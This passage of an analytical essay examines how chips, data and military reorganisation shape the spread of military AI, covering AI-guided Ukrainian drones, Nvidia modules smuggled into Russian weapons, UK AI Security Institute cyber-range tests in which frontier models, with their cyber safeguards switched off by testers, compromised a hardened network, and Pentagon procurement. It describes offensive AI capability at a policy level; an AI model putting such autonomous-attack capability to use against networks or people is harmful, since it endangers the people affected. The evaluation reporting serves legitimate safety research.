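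AI may not take so many decades to spread, because office workers can use it on the computers they already have, without a new building. But companies still have to reorganise their work to get the most from it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. If an AI agent can do the job of the engineer who would have installed it, adoption depends less on the supply of trained people and more on the supply of chips to run the agents.

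### The scarcest input

None of these technologies spread entirely on its own, and none stayed where it began. How fast each one spread depended mostly on whichever necessary input was hardest to get. If one unit of a technology needs the amounts *a₁*, *a₂* and so on of its inputs, and a country has *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, it can have at most

N = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

units. A country with 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms each, can make four bombs, and more physicists won't give it a fifth. If it gets ten times as much uranium but has enough skilled workers for only ten bombs, it can make ten, and skill has become the limit. Real inputs can partly replace one another, so the formula is too strict, but it explains why the same country can gain a great deal from a stolen document in one field and almost nothing in another.

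The scarcest input can also change. For encryption, it was once the mathematics, which governments kept secret, and later commercial software with strong encryption built in. Soviet submarine builders lacked information until their spies supplied it, and then they lacked machines. In AI, a country that wants a capability the leaders had a year ago may soon be short mainly of people who can put the model to use. Chips will probably still be the main shortage for a country trying to reach the next capability first.

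## How far does military AI depend on frontier hardware?

A shortage of frontier chips hurts some military uses of AI badly and others hardly at all, because they run on very different hardware. A drone can steer itself into a tank with a module that costs less than a cheap phone, while the models that can break into a well-secured computer network run on data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Intelligence analysis and planning also tend to need data centres, because commanders want large models to read a lot of material quickly.

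### Drones that guide themselves

Pilots normally fly small attack drones by watching live video over a radio link. The link often breaks in the last seconds of flight, when Russian jamming gets stronger or a hill blocks the signal. RBC-Ukraine reports that TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can guide the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres without the link. Its software tracks the target in the camera images and steers towards it.

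Recognizing objects in video takes very little computing. A small object-recognition network needs around 10 billion operations per image, or about 0.3 trillion operations a second at 30 images a second. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do 1,979 trillion a second. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote in 2025 that software for one predictable task, such as homing in on a target, doesn't need much processing power, memory or access to a data cloud.

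Longer-range drones use cameras to navigate. According to an official Ukrainian account in Euromaidan Press (2026), they compare the roads, rivers and contours below with satellite images loaded before take-off, so they can find their way when GPS is jammed. Near the end of the flight, the software searches the video for military equipment.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says that roughly 20 brigades use the upgrade, TFL-1. All ten drones in an early trial hit their targets, but ten drones are too few to prove much. If each had a three-in-four chance of hitting, all ten would still hit in about one such trial in 18.

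Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that AI-guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit their targets as ordinary ones (Breaking Defense, 2025). If an ordinary $500 drone hits once in five attempts, and adding a $100 guidance module raises that to three in five, the cost per hit falls from $2,500 to $1,000.

Bondar also thought Ukraine wanted to raise the share of AI-guided drones in its purchases from 0.5 to 50 per cent in 2025. Breaking Defense expected this to increase killing power twelvefold. But if half the drones become three or four times as accurate, a fleet of the same size would score only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, so the rest of the increase would have to come from buying more drones.

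Ukraine has since used AI guidance on a large scale. A defence source told Janes that Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 Hornet drones at targets inside Russia in about three months, most of them with AI guidance (Rozouvan, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and its American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed the guidance itself. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones of all kinds carry out over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure the effect of AI, because it includes drones that a pilot steers all the way.

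People still make most of the decisions. The KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, wrote in March 2026 that military AI mainly keeps a human in the loop. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a warning from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, that AI can make mistakes. It also said full autonomy was still years away, which now looks too cautious. Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

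Good footage is probably harder to get than chips for this kind of software. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video from drones. A country at peace can't easily build such a collection, even if it has plenty of processors.

### Did export controls reach these parts?

Ukrainian military intelligence has repeatedly reported finding Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, in Russian weapons. The V2U attack drone carries a $249 Jetson inside a Chinese-made mini-PC, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Tom's Hardware reported another in the MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed. The OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026) records a third in a new cruise missile called Monochrome. Markings on that processor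 suggest it was packaged as late as October 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*.

American export limits on advanced chips don't normally apply to a computer as small as the $249 Jetson. The limits start at a total processing performance in the thousands, and the Jetson's is about 270, compared with 15,800 for an H100. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells Jetsons to students, developers and start-ups, that they aren't available in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke export law.

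Russian buyers face a much broader embargo, in force since 2022. Smugglers get around it by labelling the parts as consumer gadgets and sending them in small parcels through shell companies in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, according to TechSpot. American investigators estimate that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. If all of it had been $249 Jetsons, which is unlikely, Russia would have received about 68,000 of them, with the combined arithmetic power of only about 1,150 H100s. Smuggling on this scale could therefore supply a drone programme, even though it would be far too small for a frontier data centre.

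Customs officers would have trouble finding so few parts. Russia imported $8.8 billion of material for military production in the first ten months of 2023, according to Fortune (2026), so Nvidia's share was a small fraction of 1 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, notes that export controls and sanctions had rarely targeted this kind of drone component before.

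Most of these discoveries come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in stricter sanctions. According to TechRadar, no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed which chip is in another Russian drone, the Molniya. Even a perfect embargo might soon achieve little, because Samsung makes the Jetson Orin's chip with an 8-nanometre process, and China's SMIC can already make denser chips.

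### A hardened network for $168

Cyber operations can depend much more on the frontier. Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest test so far from the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026).

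In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The institute had spent five months preparing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and its chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

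Zero Energy follows many good security practices and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, contains no deliberately planted way in. The test was still easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The results therefore better indicate what a government with unrestricted access could do than what an ordinary customer could.

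Progress had been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older and much weaker network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. A different set of tests shows a less abrupt change between the two OpenAI generations. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

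Both results can be right, because an attack on a whole network fails if any necessary step fails. With 30 such steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate of the whole attack from 4 to 74 per cent. A country whose models are moderately better might therefore be able to break into a class of networks that its rival can't.

### What could a state do with a few months' lead?

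Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A state with access to the best closed model could use that time to attack without needing many chips.

At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour, $168 buys about 23 hours on a B300, equivalent to one and a half chips working for the length of a median run. OpenAI's prices may not match its costs, so this is only a rough guide, but at that rate 100 chips could support about 65 attacks at once and some 15,000 over five months. Few intelligence services could choose that many worthwhile targets or read everything they stole.

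A small state with a hundred suitable chips and the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could be a serious threat. But OpenAI keeps the weights private, and training an equivalent model requires frontier hardware. In cyber operations, a large stock of chips matters mainly for getting the capability first.

The lead can also help with defence, because the leading state's repairs still protect it after the rival catches up. The rival can then use its own model to find and remove intruders, so the leader keeps only the information it has already taken and any access the rival misses.

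Attackers may gain more from the head start than defenders. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker doesn't mind if an AI agent breaks something on the target's network, but a defender has to persuade colleagues to let an agent change systems they depend on and to accept the interruptions.

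Many targets can be attacked without a frontier model, however. In September 2026, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software, used with cheap open models or with closed models obtained through illegal resellers. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

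Open models are also cheaper to use. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. A lead of a few months should matter most against networks that are well maintained but still vulnerable, because almost anyone can break into a badly maintained one. No published test shows how the new models would do against a military network with alert defenders.

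### How do armed forces get AI?

The Pentagon buys its most capable models from private companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It has since signed agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Nvidia to bring frontier AI onto classified networks, according to Capri. It is also spending heavily on cheaper hardware, with more than $54 billion set aside for drones and autonomous warfare in its 2027 budget.

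An army that uses a closed model depends on the company that supplies it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, while OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to "all lawful use". In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Capri mentions reports that Anthropic staff are nonetheless working at the National Security Agency to prepare Mythos for hacking, possibly against Chinese and Iranian networks.

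Foreign armies that rent American computing power depend on the companies even more. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack of 7 October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Capri adds that the CLOUD Act, an American law, can force American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad, including users' prompts and a model's responses.

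China's armed forces also rely on suppliers outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. About three quarters of the organisations that had won at least two contracts came from outside that industry.

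An open-weight model suits an army that doesn't want a supplier to see its questions or switch the model off. In November 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Meta's Llama by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army. Attention then moved to Chinese models, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had already presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model.

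CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. After the export controls began, the military kept looking for banned Nvidia chips, but often in tiny numbers. One unit in Wuxi asked for three A100s and later for a single H100, according to tenders that Reuters reviewed in January 2024. Four chips can't train a frontier model, but they can run or adapt a small one, and export controls are unlikely to catch so small a shipment. By 2025, more military suppliers were promising to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's Ascend chips.

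Tenders are imperfect evidence. They leave out secret purchases, and they don't show whether a requested chip arrived or whether any of these systems works well.

### Cost and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes a theory of military innovation that gives hardware a smaller role. He argues that an innovation's spread depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to change to use it. Cost is a lower barrier if the technology also has civilian uses, because companies then pay for much of the development. Change is hardest for old organisations that have a fixed idea of their task and seldom experiment.

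Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to learn a new way of fighting, so only a few countries have ever used them well. Suicide bombing costs very little but forces a group to change how it recruits and operates. Younger groups such as Hamas adopted it, while the Provisional IRA, which had long-established methods, did not. The richest powers should keep their advantage if an innovation is expensive but easy to fit into existing forces, but a poorer and more flexible country may overtake them if it is cheap and disruptive.

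The table applies the theory to four uses of AI. The ratings for organisational change are rough judgements.

| Use | Cost | Organisational change | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance modules for an existing drone force | About $100 per drone | Little | Almost everyone, quickly |
| An army that fights mainly with drones | Low per drone | Great | Flexible armies, rich or poor |
| Cyber attacks with a frontier model | Very high to develop, about $168 per attempt | Moderate | The developer's country, then its followers |
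| Targeting and planning with large models | High, because an army needs many copies | Great | Armies that are both rich and flexible |

The evidence on drones fits the theory well. New users can reportedly learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds, and both sides in Ukraine soon had similar guidance. Reorganising an army around drones is much harder. Ukraine created a branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Fedorov now wants an "Army of Robots". In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, admitted in a memorandum that American units lacked the small lethal drones that a modern battlefield requires. The United States had most of the world's AI chips at the time, so a lack of computing power did not cause the shortage.

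Ukraine also changed because it was fighting for survival, which would make almost any organisation more flexible. This points to a weakness in the theory, because an army's willingness to change is hard to measure before a war and easy to attribute afterwards to whichever army did well.

Planning and targeting with AI require both computing power and reorganisation. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a software system that combines data from many sensors and suggests targets. After years of exercises with the software's developers, the corps could match, with about 20 people, a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Another army could buy the same software and chips and still use 2,000 people if it didn't change how they worked.

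The view that compute determines AI power is partly compatible with Horowitz's theory, because chips are one of the costs of military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that commercial development would help military AI spread, but that expensive computing hardware could slow the spread of the most advanced systems. This describes 2026 well. Compute largely determines who first gets a model like GPT-6.2 Astra and how much video and intercepted communication an intelligence service can process each day. It has much less influence on who can build effective drones or whether an army's staff use a model well.

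### What if the data centres or factories stop?

Large models run in data centres, which an enemy can attack and put out of action. Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). Ukraine kept its data safe by copying it to data centres abroad. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones costing far less than the hardware inside struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

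Moving the work abroad makes an army dependent on cables instead. According to Capri, American technology giants own about 70 per cent of usable undersea cables. In February 2023 ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands, leaving residents with very poor internet for around 50 days. A drone that carries its own processor can keep working without a connection.

Drone makers have a different weakness, their dependence on Chinese parts. When China sanctioned the American manufacturer Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. Even cheap parts can be hard to replace quickly, but far more companies can learn to make batteries than advanced chips.

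TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan. China could stop production by blockading the island, without hitting a factory. Taiwan imports more than nine tenths of its energy. Natural gas provides over 40 per cent of its electricity, but Taiwan stores only enough gas for about two weeks. A blockade would also keep out chemicals, spare parts and the foreign engineers who service the machines.

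Chips already in data centres would keep working. By the estimates used earlier, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders, and the rest of the world would have about 18 million if it took back the chips that Chinese companies rent. If Nvidia delivered nothing for a year and Huawei made another 0.9 million, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If Nvidia instead delivered the 23 million expected for 2026, the ratio would rise to about 15 to 1.

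In a one-year blockade, the United States and its partners would therefore lose much of the lead they would otherwise have had, but they would still be well ahead. A longer blockade would do far more damage, because new factories take years to build. The calculation also oversimplifies both sides' chip supply. TSMC's factory in Arizona has made Nvidia's Blackwell chips since October 2025, although most of the packaging is still done in Taiwan. Huawei depends partly on foreign memory, which a war would probably cut off.

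A war over Taiwan would badly hurt China too. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that it would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of global output. Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield", because China and the United States would both suffer if it stopped. Export controls may have weakened that shield. A China that can't buy TSMC's best AI chips has less to lose if the factories close, and a successful blockade would set back its rivals' AI industries more than its own.
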